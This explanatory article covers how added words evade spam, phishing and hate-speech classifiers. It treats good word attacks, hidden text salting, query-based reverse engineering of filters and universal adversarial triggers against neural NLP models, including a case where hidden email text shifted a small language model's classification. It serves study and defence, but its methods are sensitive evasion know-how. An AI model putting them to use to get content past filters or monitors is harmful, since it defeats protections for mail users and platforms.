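# Evading text classifiers by adding misleading features, and whether retraining stops it

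## What does it mean to add misleading features to a text, and who does it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and investigators can use them to estimate who wrote an anonymous text. Developers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. Instead, a learning algorithm works out which properties of texts go with which category, using examples that people have already labeled. The classifier therefore relies on statistical patterns in words and characters, and a writer who knows or guesses some of those patterns can exploit them. For example, a spammer can add a few sentences from an ordinary office email to the end of a message, which leaves the sales pitch intact but changes the evidence the classifier uses.

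The idea is about as old as statistical spam filtering. The first demonstrations against spam filters date to 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### From text to label

A classifier first turns a text into features, which are measurable properties such as the presence of a word or a sequence of characters. It then combines the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold to determine the label.

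In a hypothetical example, a spam filter receives the message "Claim your free prize today" and checks only which words occur in it. Each word has a weight learned in training, which is positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in ordinary mail.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| prize | +2.0 |
| claim | +1.5 |
| free | +1.0 |
| today | +0.5 |
| meeting | −1.5 |
| agenda | −1.5 |
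| attached | −0.5 |
| Thursday | −0.5 |
| any other word | 0 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words present and labels a message as spam if the sum is above 3. The prize message scores 1.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 5.0, so the filter labels it as spam. If the sender appends "Meeting agenda attached Thursday", the four new words lower the score by 4.0 to 1.0, and the message passes as ordinary mail with the offer unchanged.

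Working classifiers are more elaborate. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reproduced seven published models for detecting hate speech. Some used short runs of characters as features and others used words, and the methods ranged from weighted sums much like the one above to neural networks. A neural network doesn't compute its score as a plain sum, but it still turns text into features, features into a score, and the score into a label.

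### Adding, replacing and removing

Obfuscation is any deliberate change to a text that hides a property from a classifier, and adding words is one way to do it. The sender of the prize message could instead replace letters and write "fr33 pr1ze". The toy filter has no weight for either misspelling, so the score drops to 2.0. Removing the two words and writing "Claim yours today" gives the same score, but no longer tells the reader that there is a prize.

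Adding words lets the sender keep the original message whole. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise distinguish word appending, which puts unrelated material beside the unaltered text, from changes to words (typos, digits for letters) and to word boundaries (extra or missing spaces). A spelling corrector could turn "pr1ze" back into "prize", and a classifier that reads characters will still find familiar fragments in a misspelt word. Neither defence helps much against an added word like "agenda", which is correctly spelt and in ordinary use, so evidence about one technique should not be read as evidence about the other. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, a title that alludes to writing digits for letters, report that their best attack got 86.8% of hateful texts past detection. This suggests that altered text still defeats modern detectors, but it doesn't show how well appended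 words would have done.

An adversarial example is a text altered so that a model gets it wrong but a human reader's judgement of it stays the same. The disguised prize message is one, because readers still see a dubious offer, now followed by an odd line about a meeting.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label, without changing the classifier's weights. The good word attack, which Lowd and Meek tested on spam filters in 2005, is an evasion attack that adds words typical of the harmless class and leaves the original message intact.

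Data poisoning happens earlier, while the classifier is being built. The attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the model trained on them behaves wrongly. In the toy filter, this changes the weights themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such attacks, gives the example of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. If enough training messages marked as spam contain words from legitimate mail, the filter gives legitimate mail higher spam scores.

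The sources do not always distinguish "poisoning" from "evasion". *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) uses "poisoning" both for attempts to get spam delivered, which are evasion, and for attempts to make a filter block innocent mail, which work through the filter's training data. In *Why attackers are using hidden text salting to evade email filters*, the security group Cisco Talos also gives "poisoning" as another name for hidden text in emails, although the purpose of that text is evasion.

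People confuse evasion with poisoning because one message can do both in turn. Suppose the disguised prize message reaches an inbox and the recipient reports it as spam. If the mail service adds reported messages to its training data, the words "meeting" and "agenda" now appear in an example of spam. Graham-Cumming quotes the filter vendor Postini, which warned that users who correct the filter's mistake also train the filter to associate good words with spam, though he points out that Postini sold a competing kind of filter. A disguised text counts as evasion when it gets past the filter and as poisoning when it changes the filter through later training, even if the sender didn't plan the second effect.

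### Spammers and hidden text

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted organisation to obtain money or passwords. People who send phishing or spam want to reach many inboxes, and unlike most other writers, they can hide added text from their readers. An email contains code that tells the mail program how to display it, and a sender can use that code to keep the added text off the screen. The recipient sees only the intended message, but a filter that reads the raw code also processes the hidden text. Security companies call this text salting.

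In July 2026 the security company Barracuda reported, in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), that it had detected more than a million such attacks since April, all part of one campaign that promised rewards and gift cards. The hidden passages were stories, small talk and project notes, with words such as "puppy", "notes" and "book" to offset "rewards", "expires" and "card". This is a good word attack in which the added words are hidden from the reader. Barracuda sells email protection, and its figure counts messages that it caught, so the figure is evidence of how often senders try the technique but little evidence of how often they succeed. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, takes its count from Barracuda and so does not independently confirm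 it.

In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation during 2024. Fifty-nine of them (15.3%) hid meaningful harmless text, such as news articles and passages from Wikipedia, while 47.0% put the message in an image. The researchers also ran every email through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, and found no statistically significant link between hidden meaningful text and the spam score. This is only weak evidence that the technique fails, because the test covered one configuration of one filter, and the researchers suspect that senders aim hidden text at a different target, classifiers that learn from the wording of whole messages.

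Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes some of those other targets. One English-language phishing email contained hidden French words, which confused Microsoft's language detection. In another case, Talos gave a phishing email's code to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and a short hidden addition changed how the model classified the email's intent, from "neutral" to "positive". Talos presents these cases as illustrations and gives no success rate.

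A filter can discard any text the recipient would not see, and Talos recommends doing so before any classifier processes the message. Treating hidden text as a sign of spam is riskier. Talos found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but legitimate senders also hide material, such as alternative layouts for phones and large screens. Discarding hidden text does not help if the spammer leaves the added text, such as the line about the meeting agenda, visible to the recipient.

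### Abusive posters and people who want privacy

People who post abuse face a different constraint, since they want their target to read and understand the message. Gröndahl and colleagues assume that such a person controls the wording of a post, cannot look inside the detector, and needs the post to keep its hateful meaning. Adding a friendly word or two meets these conditions, because a human reader will probably still recognize the post as hateful.

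Other writers use the same methods to protect themselves. An employee who leaks a memo may fear that the employer will compare its style with staff emails, and someone who posts under a pseudonym may not want software to estimate their age or gender from their word choice. Both can mix in features typical of another person or group. Goldblum and colleagues describe similar tools for photographs, which alter people's pictures before they post them so that face recognition systems built from scraped images cannot match them. One of these tools, Fawkes, later proved ineffective against real-world systems.

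These groups need the disguise to last for different lengths of time. A spammer needs it to work only until the message is delivered, and can send a new version the next day. An abusive post has to evade detection for as long as the platform might rescan it. A leaked memo can't be changed once it is published, and anyone with a copy can run a better classifier on it years later.

The technical literature calls anyone who adds misleading features an "attacker" and whoever runs the classifier the "defender". These terms describe roles and imply no moral judgement. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of face recognition, where the system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and a defence that works against one works against the other. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviewed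 the impact statements that researchers in this field attached to their papers for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Most of these researchers assumed that attackers are bad, that defenders are good and that making a system robust is desirable whatever the system is for. Few people would object to a robust spam filter, but the same robustness is harmful in software that unmasks a whistleblower.

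### Retraining, and how to measure its effect

The obvious response to a disguise is to retrain the classifier, which means fitting it again on new or additional labelled texts. Adversarial training is training or retraining on attacked examples with their correct labels. In the toy case, the operator adds disguised prize messages to the training data and marks them as spam. If this raises the weights of "meeting", "agenda", "attached" and "Thursday" to zero, the disguised message scores 5.0 again and the filter catches it.

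Retraining the filter can also create false positives, which are harmless texts that the classifier labels as harmful. A colleague's email, "Thursday meeting agenda: free prize draw today", scored 0 before retraining. It now scores 3.5, and the filter labels it as spam. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Many studies sum up performance in one number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly in the class, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier flags, by taking their harmonic mean:

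F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them abusive. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. The abusive posters then add friendly words to their posts, and the classifier flags only 30 posts, 10 of them abusive. F1 falls to 0.15, although there are 20 false positives in both cases.

Some papers average the F1 scores of all classes, which can make a classifier that detects nothing look better than it is. One dataset that Gröndahl and colleagues used has 1,430 hateful tweets among 24,783. A classifier that never flagged a tweet would have an F1 of 0 for the hateful class and about 0.97 for the non-hateful class, so its average would be close to 0.5.

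### Three questions about survival

How well retraining works depends on whether the attacker adapts to it. In a fixed attack, the spammer keeps appending the same four words after the classifier has been retrained. An adaptive attacker searches for a new attack against the retrained classifier and might find that adding "invoice" or "holiday" now works. Studies that test only fixed attacks can make retraining look more effective than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single research team circumvented with adaptive attacks.

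Asking whether retraining stops evasion therefore raises three questions. One is whether a text that fooled the old classifier still fools the new one. This matters most to the person who wrote the leaked memo, who cannot revise it. For spam, the early evidence favoured the defender, since Graham-Cumming reads the 2005 good word experiments as showing that retraining stopped every attack tested.

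Another question is whether the retrained classifier also resists attacks it has not seen. Robustness transfer is the degree to which training against one attack protects against another. The toy filter has none, because it has new weights for only four words and no defence against a fifth. A high F1 score on the old disguised messages would not reveal this.

Robustness may not last, because mail services and platforms routinely update their classifiers as language and topics change. If the operator of the toy filter later retrains it on a new month of ordinary mail without the disguised messages, "meeting" and "agenda" may return to their old negative weights, and the spammer's original four words would work again.

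## How do added words get a message past a simple filter?

A real filter calculates its weights from labelled mail, whereas the toy filter's were arbitrary. The calculation explains why a few ordinary words can cancel out a sales pitch. In the early 2000s the most popular method was naive Bayes, and the first good word attacks mainly targeted filters that used it.

### Where the weights come from

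A naive Bayes filter estimates the odds that a message is spam, meaning the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. It starts from the prior odds, which are the odds for mail in general. If four out of five training messages are spam, the prior odds are 4 to 1. Following Bayes' theorem, the filter then multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probability of the message's words in spam to their probability in legitimate mail.

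Most combinations of words are too rare for a filter to count directly. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This is false, since "claim" and "prize" tend to turn up together, and it is why the method is called naive. But it splits the ratio for the whole message into one ratio per word:

odds of spam = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | legitimate)] × [P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | legitimate)] × …

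Here P(word 1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the first word. Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + log [P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | legitimate)] + log [P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | legitimate)] + …

The first term is the same for every message, and each of the others is the weight of one word. Suppose "prize" occurs in 5% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm gives "prize" a weight of about +2.3. If "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, its weight is about −2.3, and a message that contains both words scores the same as if it had neither. (A filter that also counts absent words as evidence has a small extra term for each of them, but these terms fold into the constant and the weights, so the score is still a sum.)

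The spammer exploits the independence assumption. A person who reads about a prize and then about a meeting agenda notices that the two don't belong together, but the sum has no term for how words combine. "Prize" contributes +2.3 and "meeting" contributes −2.3, regardless of the words around them or where they appear in the message.

Logistic regression, which the spam literature calls maximum entropy or "maxent", leads to the same kind of score:

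score = λ₀ + λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + …

Each X is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, each λ is a weight, and λ₀ is a constant that serves as the prior. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that the two methods share this form but set the weights differently. Naive Bayes sets each weight from the counts for that word alone. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the training labels as well as possible. If "claim" and "prize" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide it between the two words.

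### Closing the gap to the threshold

Both filters can therefore be beaten by the same arithmetic as the toy filter. A spam message that scores 2.5 against a threshold of 1.0 has a gap of 1.5 to close, and two added words with weights of −1.0 each bring it down to 0.5. In general:

number of words needed = (score − threshold) / average size of the added words' negative weights

rounded up to a whole word. Words with an average weight of −0.1 would close the same gap with 15 additions, and words that average −0.01 would need 150. If the filter only records whether a word is present, writing "meeting" ten times achieves no more than writing it once, so the sender needs a list of different words.

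In *So Far, So Good*, an essay on the first year of widespread Bayesian filtering, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) concluded that spammers can get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. He was not very worried about added good words. In a 2002 passage that Graham-Cumming quotes, Graham argued that neutral words would not be enough. Spammers would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names or terms from work, but these differ from person to person and spammers have no way of knowing them.

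Later evidence supports part of this. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained a linear classifier on public collections of mail and extracted the words that did most to make spam look legitimate. For mail from the energy company Enron, the list had 11 words, including "kaminski", "erisk" and "enrononline". For a linguists' mailing list, it had 23, including "phonetic", "grammar" and "workshop". These words would do little to help a message sent to anyone else. But Tang and Li kept only words that never occurred in spam, which favours names and jargon, so their lists don't show that every good word is specific to one group of recipients. Graham's argument also assumes that each recipient has a personal filter. Large mail services often train one filter for everybody, and its good words are much easier to guess.

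### Guessing good words without access to the filter

Lowd and Meek tested this second situation. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. They then tested the filters on 10,000 messages that different users received in the first week of that May. The filters had almost 290,000 features, including words from the subject line and body and properties of the message headers.

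Any filter can catch more spam if it is allowed to block more legitimate mail. To compare the two filters fairly, Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that each filter misclassified 10% of legitimate messages as spam. That is far more than most users would tolerate, though some of these "errors" were messages that users had labelled wrongly. The high rate probably doesn't exaggerate the danger, because the filters were more vulnerable when the researchers briefly tried 5%. This is what one would expect, since blocking less legitimate mail requires a higher threshold, and the spammer then doesn't have to lower a message's score as much to get it through.

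They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, a word with a weight of −0.01 closes 1% of the gap for that message, and adding words whose weights total −1 is enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The researchers could therefore use the typical weight of the words on a list to work out how many a spammer would need, without building and sending every disguised message.

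A spammer who can't observe the filter has to guess which words to add, which Lowd and Meek call a passive attack. They tried three ways of guessing. The first was to pick random words from a dictionary. The second was to pick the most frequent words in four collections of ordinary English: Reuters news articles, written British English, spoken British English, and messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third was to pick the words that were most common in these collections relative to an archive of spam. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Its last two rows are for attackers who can test messages on the filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

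| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | never enough | never enough |
| Frequent words, four collections | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent relative to spam, Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent relative to spam, written English | 133 | 305 |
| Frequent relative to spam, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequent relative to spam, Usenet | 257 | 149 |
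| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. On average, adding 132 of them raised the naive Bayes score by as much as the spammer needed to lower it. Lowd and Meek explain this with a point Graham-Cumming made in 2004. Most email was spam by then, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. An unusual word such as "quagmire" would therefore have appeared in the training data mostly as padding, which gave it a positive weight.

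Frequent words did better but were still inefficient. A word like "because" is common in all kinds of writing, including spam, so the ratio behind its weight is close to 1 and the weight is close to zero. Comparing a word's frequency with its frequency in spam solves this problem, because naive Bayes calculates its weights in a similar way. A spammer with the filter's own training data could reproduce those weights exactly, but an approximation from public collections of text was enough to bring the number of words down to 112.

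Fewer than 150 words can defeat either filter, but this usual summary slightly overstates how easy the attack is, because it relies on a different word list for each filter. The Reuters list needed 112 words against naive Bayes and the Usenet list needed 149 against maximum entropy, but each was the worst of the four lists against the other filter. A spammer who didn't know which kind of filter was in use would have done best with the spoken English list, which needed 256 words to defeat both, still only a few paragraphs of text.

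### Do common words work better than random ones?

In 2004, a year before Lowd and Meek's study, Wittel and Wu ran a narrower test, described in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam message, an advertisement for anti-spyware software. For each number of words, they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words, after removing those typical of spam.

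CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", gave these results for each 1,000 messages:

| Words added | Random words: unsure | Random words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Wittel and Wu conclude that an attacker needs only about a quarter as many common words as random ones. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes labeled no messages as legitimate, so Graham-Cumming's summary that 50 were enough to get spam past the filter is true only if "unsure" counts as a success.

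They also added the original, undisguised advertisement to SpamBayes' training data. With 100 common words added to each message, 735 messages in 1,000 then passed as legitimate, down from 943. With 200 words, all of them still passed. This makes sense if the score is a sum, because training on the undisguised message strengthens the evidence from its own few words but doesn't change the weights of the good words that the spammer adds.

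Both studies found that common words worked better than random ones against the filters that added words could fool. Wittel and Wu got most of their messages past SpamBayes by adding 400 random words, while Lowd and Meek found that random words backfire. Graham-Cumming's 2004 result is closer to Lowd and Meek's, since only 0.04% of his messages with random words reached the inbox. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training data or scoring might explain why their result conflicts with his.

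Lowd and Meek's finding deserves more weight than Wittel and Wu's. Wittel and Wu disguised only one message, and other developers criticised their test emails for containing very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. The added words therefore had less evidence to outweigh. Their result for CRM114 still shows that a list of words that defeats one statistical filter can fail completely against another. Common words often pushed CRM114's score towards spam, and Wittel and Wu suspect that some of the added words formed sequences that the filter associated with spam.

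### What yes-or-no answers reveal

The last two rows of Lowd and Meek's table cover attacks in which the spammer can send test messages and find out which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek call these active attacks. The spammer sees only the filter's label for each message, not its score or the filter's weights, but the label is informative when the message is close to the threshold.

Suppose again that the threshold is 1.0, and the attacker has a message that scores 1.1, so the filter just barely blocks it. The attacker adds "invoice", and the filter now lets the message through. The weight of "invoice" must therefore be −0.1 or lower. If the filter had still blocked the message, the word would be useless or nearly so. The attacker doesn't need to know any of these numbers, only that the original message was close to the threshold.

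In principle, it is easy to find a message near the filter's threshold. The attacker starts with a message that the filter accepts and changes it, one word at a time, into one that the filter blocks. The label must switch at some step. The versions just before and after the switch differ by a single word, so both are probably near the threshold.

An attacker can use the same idea to rank words by strength. If the attacker first adds a spammy word with a weight of +0.5, the message scores 1.6, and only a good word with a weight of −0.6 or lower can get it through. Each spammy word therefore separates stronger good words from weaker ones. Ranking good words takes many more test messages than collecting them, which is why the best lists in the table needed more than 60,000 test messages and the simpler lists only 3,000 to 4,000.

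This attack is more worthwhile against a larger target. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Their attacker also had an advantage over a real spammer, because all 23,000 words that the attacks searched had a non-zero weight in the filters. A real spammer would waste some test messages on words that the filter ignores.

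The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of false positives. It was also much easier to defeat for an attacker who could send test messages, who needed 9 added words to get past it and 29 to get past naive Bayes. Its strongest negative weight was −0.63 on the rescaled measure, so one feature could close almost two thirds of the gap to the filter's threshold, while the strongest in naive Bayes was −0.13. Attackers found these features by testing messages, but general word lists rarely included them, and three of the four lists in the passive attack did worse against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek also trained a version with smaller weights that was harder to attack, but a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is still a poor measure of how hard it is to evade.

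A spammer can send test messages to find words that get spam past a filter. Graham-Cumming tried a crude version of this in 2004, sending 10,000 messages with random words to one user. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the email. He found a small set of words that could get a spam through. He considers the attack impractical and easy to stop, since a mail program can refuse to load remote images and a mail server can withhold error reports. These defences work only if the spammer has no other way to see the result. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) point out in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that a spammer can open an account on a public mail service and send the test messages to it.

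Giving inconsistent answers is not a reliable solution either. If a filter mislabels messages at random with a fixed probability, the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If it adds more errors near the threshold, the attacker may be able to use those errors to locate the threshold. In both cases, the filter also makes more mistakes on everyone else's mail.

### The cheapest disguise

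A spammer can beat a filter without knowing every weight in it, by finding one version of the message that gets through and still sells the product. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, state this as a mathematical problem called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. In ACRE, the attacker knows the features but not the weights, starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can check how the filter labels any other message.

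The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how far a message departs from the one the attacker would most like to send:

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + …

Here x* is the ideal message, x is the altered one, and each a is the penalty for changing one feature by one unit. The goal is to find the message with the lowest total penalty among those the filter accepts, or another accepted message whose total is at most some fixed multiple of that minimum.

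The best way to disguise a message depends on the cost assigned to each change. The toy filter gives "Claim your free prize today" a score of 5.0 and blocks anything above 3. If every change costs 1, the lowest-cost disguise is to delete "prize". This lowers the score to exactly 3.0, so the message gets through, but its readers no longer learn that there is a prize. If deleting "prize" costs 10 and every other change costs 1, the lowest-cost disguise costs 2, and adding "meeting" and "agenda" is one way to achieve it.

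Lowd and Meek call an attack efficient if the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with the square of the number of features, rather than doubling with each new feature. They prove two main results for linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes and logistic regression.

The first is for continuous features, which the attacker can change by any amount. An efficient attack can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. To find it, the attacker varies one feature at a time until the label switches, narrows down the switching point by repeated halving, and compares the results.

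Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent and the attacker can't add more of the best one. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from words with tiny weights. Such a word can change the label only if some combination of the other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and in the worst case, finding that combination may require trying a vast number of them.

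The second result shows that the attacker can do well without settling that question. If all changes count equally, an efficient attack always finds a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attack starts from a message the filter accepts, undoes any unnecessary changes, and replaces pairs of changes with a single different change where it can. In the toy example, suppose the sender has added "meeting", "agenda", "attached" and "Thursday". The message still passes without "Thursday" and "attached", so the sender removes them. Deleting "prize" can then replace both remaining additions, which reduces the number of changes from four to one.

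The method stops when neither kind of improvement is possible. Any other disguise must then use at least half as many changes as the current message. If one used fewer, its changes would have a larger average effect on the filter, and at least one would be strong enough to replace two of the weaker changes in the current message, so the method would not have stopped.

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this method on the Hotmail filters, and it did better than the guarantee. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The typical result took 14% to 17% more changes than the true minimum, and the worst took 50% more. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the search to the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few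 more changes. These figures leave out the runs in which the attack couldn't start because it found no pair of messages on either side of the threshold (16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy).

The guarantee for words holds only when every change counts equally, so that deleting "prize" is no worse than adding "meeting". A spammer who adds good words to keep the sales pitch intact doesn't weigh changes equally, and Lowd and Meek prove nothing about words for that case. Counting changes also doesn't measure how suspicious the result looks to the recipient. Their other experiments suggest that a spammer who only adds words can still succeed with a short list, but they tested only two filters and didn't prove that this holds in general.

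Nelson and colleagues later extended the analysis to classifiers for which either the blocked messages or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members never leaves the set. Linear classifiers are the simplest case. They proved that when features vary continuously and costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's formula, an attacker can efficiently find a disguise of nearly minimal cost without working out where the boundary lies. For linear classifiers, one of their methods also needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a broader result by Vorobeychik and Li, that any classifier that can be learned efficiently can also be reverse engineered efficiently. For classifiers that randomise their answers, the attacker's success depends on how the defender randomises.

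Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter doesn't change while the attacker is testing it. At the end of *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek ask whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today will be useful tomorrow. In their study of good words, the only defence they found effective was frequent retraining.

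## Why are neural text classifiers fooled by added text too?

A linear filter adds up one weight per word, so a good word counts in the sender's favour whatever words surround it. A neural network instead represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through layers of calculation that let one word's effect depend on the others. In principle, it could learn that a friendly sentence does not cancel the insult beside it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including one that resists attack. But ordinary training only requires the network to get the training examples right.

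### The texts an attacker can reach

Whether a classifier resists added text depends on how much text the attacker may add. Let x be the original text, V the vocabulary and k the largest number of words the attacker will add. The set of reachable texts is:

R_k(x) = {every text made by inserting at most k words from V into x, with the words of x unchanged and in their original order}

A classifier resists the attack on a hateful post x if it gives the label "hateful" to every text in R_k(x) that is still hateful.

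The worst case for the toy spam filter is easy to find, because the attacker just adds the words with the most negative weights. One added word (k = 1) can lower the prize message's score from 5.0 to 3.5, which is still above the threshold of 3, so the filter catches it. A second word (k = 2) can lower the score to 2.0, and the message gets through. An attacker can't choose words this way against a neural network, because a word's effect depends on its context, and there are too many possible additions to check them all. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, there are about 12 trillion ways to put three words in front of a text. Most studies therefore search for one text that gets through, and a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

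Research on images allows the attacker a different set of changes. An image is a grid of numbers, and the attacker may change every number by up to some small amount ε. In one example, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network mislabelled a photograph that looked unchanged. An attacker can't change a word this slightly, because no word lies 0.007 away from "prize". In theory, the attacker could shift the word's embedding by that amount, but the result would usually not be the embedding of any word.

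For text, it makes more sense to count the changes than to measure their size. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this for neural networks in general. It argues that when a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions, changing a few coordinates is naturally enough to cross from one region to another. Changing a few coordinates is closer to adding words, although the coordinates in the paper's model are continuous numbers.

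Added words can also change what a text means, which an invisible change to a photograph cannot do. An insult followed by "is what my racist uncle says" may no longer be hateful, so someone has to check that the original label is still correct after the attack. But according to *The King is Naked* (2021), most research on text has borrowed its idea of robustness from computer vision, where it means that minor changes don't alter the label. Adding a hundred words is not a minor change, so a classifier that withstands typos and synonyms may still fail against it.

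### Universal triggers

The best-known demonstration that added words can fool neural networks is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of words that would change the label of almost any text. Their search needs access to the model's internals. It puts placeholder words in front of a batch of texts, estimates how each possible replacement would change the model's errors, keeps the most damaging ones and repeats. Anyone can then use the finished trigger without that access.

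In one test, Wallace and colleagues attacked a recurrent neural network that labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They searched for words that would make the network mislabel reviews when added to them, but excluded words that express an opinion, since adding "terrible" to a favourable review would be a trivial attack. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer additions were more effective, but even a single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, compared with 13% for ten words.

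A second test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence. They searched for these words using the first two models in the table, but not the third.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (not used in search) |
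|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

Adding "nobody" could change what the sentence means, so some of those errors may be defensible, but the errors caused by "championship" are harder to defend. Triggers were much less effective on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot create that overlap for every pair.

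The triggers were almost as effective on the third model, but all three models were trained on the same dataset and so could have learned the same weaknesses. Transfer was less consistent in a reading comprehension test, where a trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's chosen answer 48.3% of the time on the model it was made for and 4.2% to 21.9% of the time on three others.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generated triggers that read more naturally and are therefore harder to detect. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, used the film reviews again and showed that a crude attack can work without searching for triggers. They took three of the most frequent words from the positive training reviews, "good", "funny" and "comedy", and put them in front of negative reviews, which reduced accuracy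 from 0.89 to 0.44. Adding frequent words from the negative training reviews, "bad", "much" and "characters", to positive reviews reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.38.

The triggers that Arockiaraj and colleagues found by search did more damage, with accuracies as low as 0.04 and 0.12, but they included phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who read that in front of a favourable review might also hesitate to call the review favourable. Wallace and colleagues didn't allow opinion words, so the lower accuracies in the Arockiaraj study aren't evidence that triggers have become stronger.

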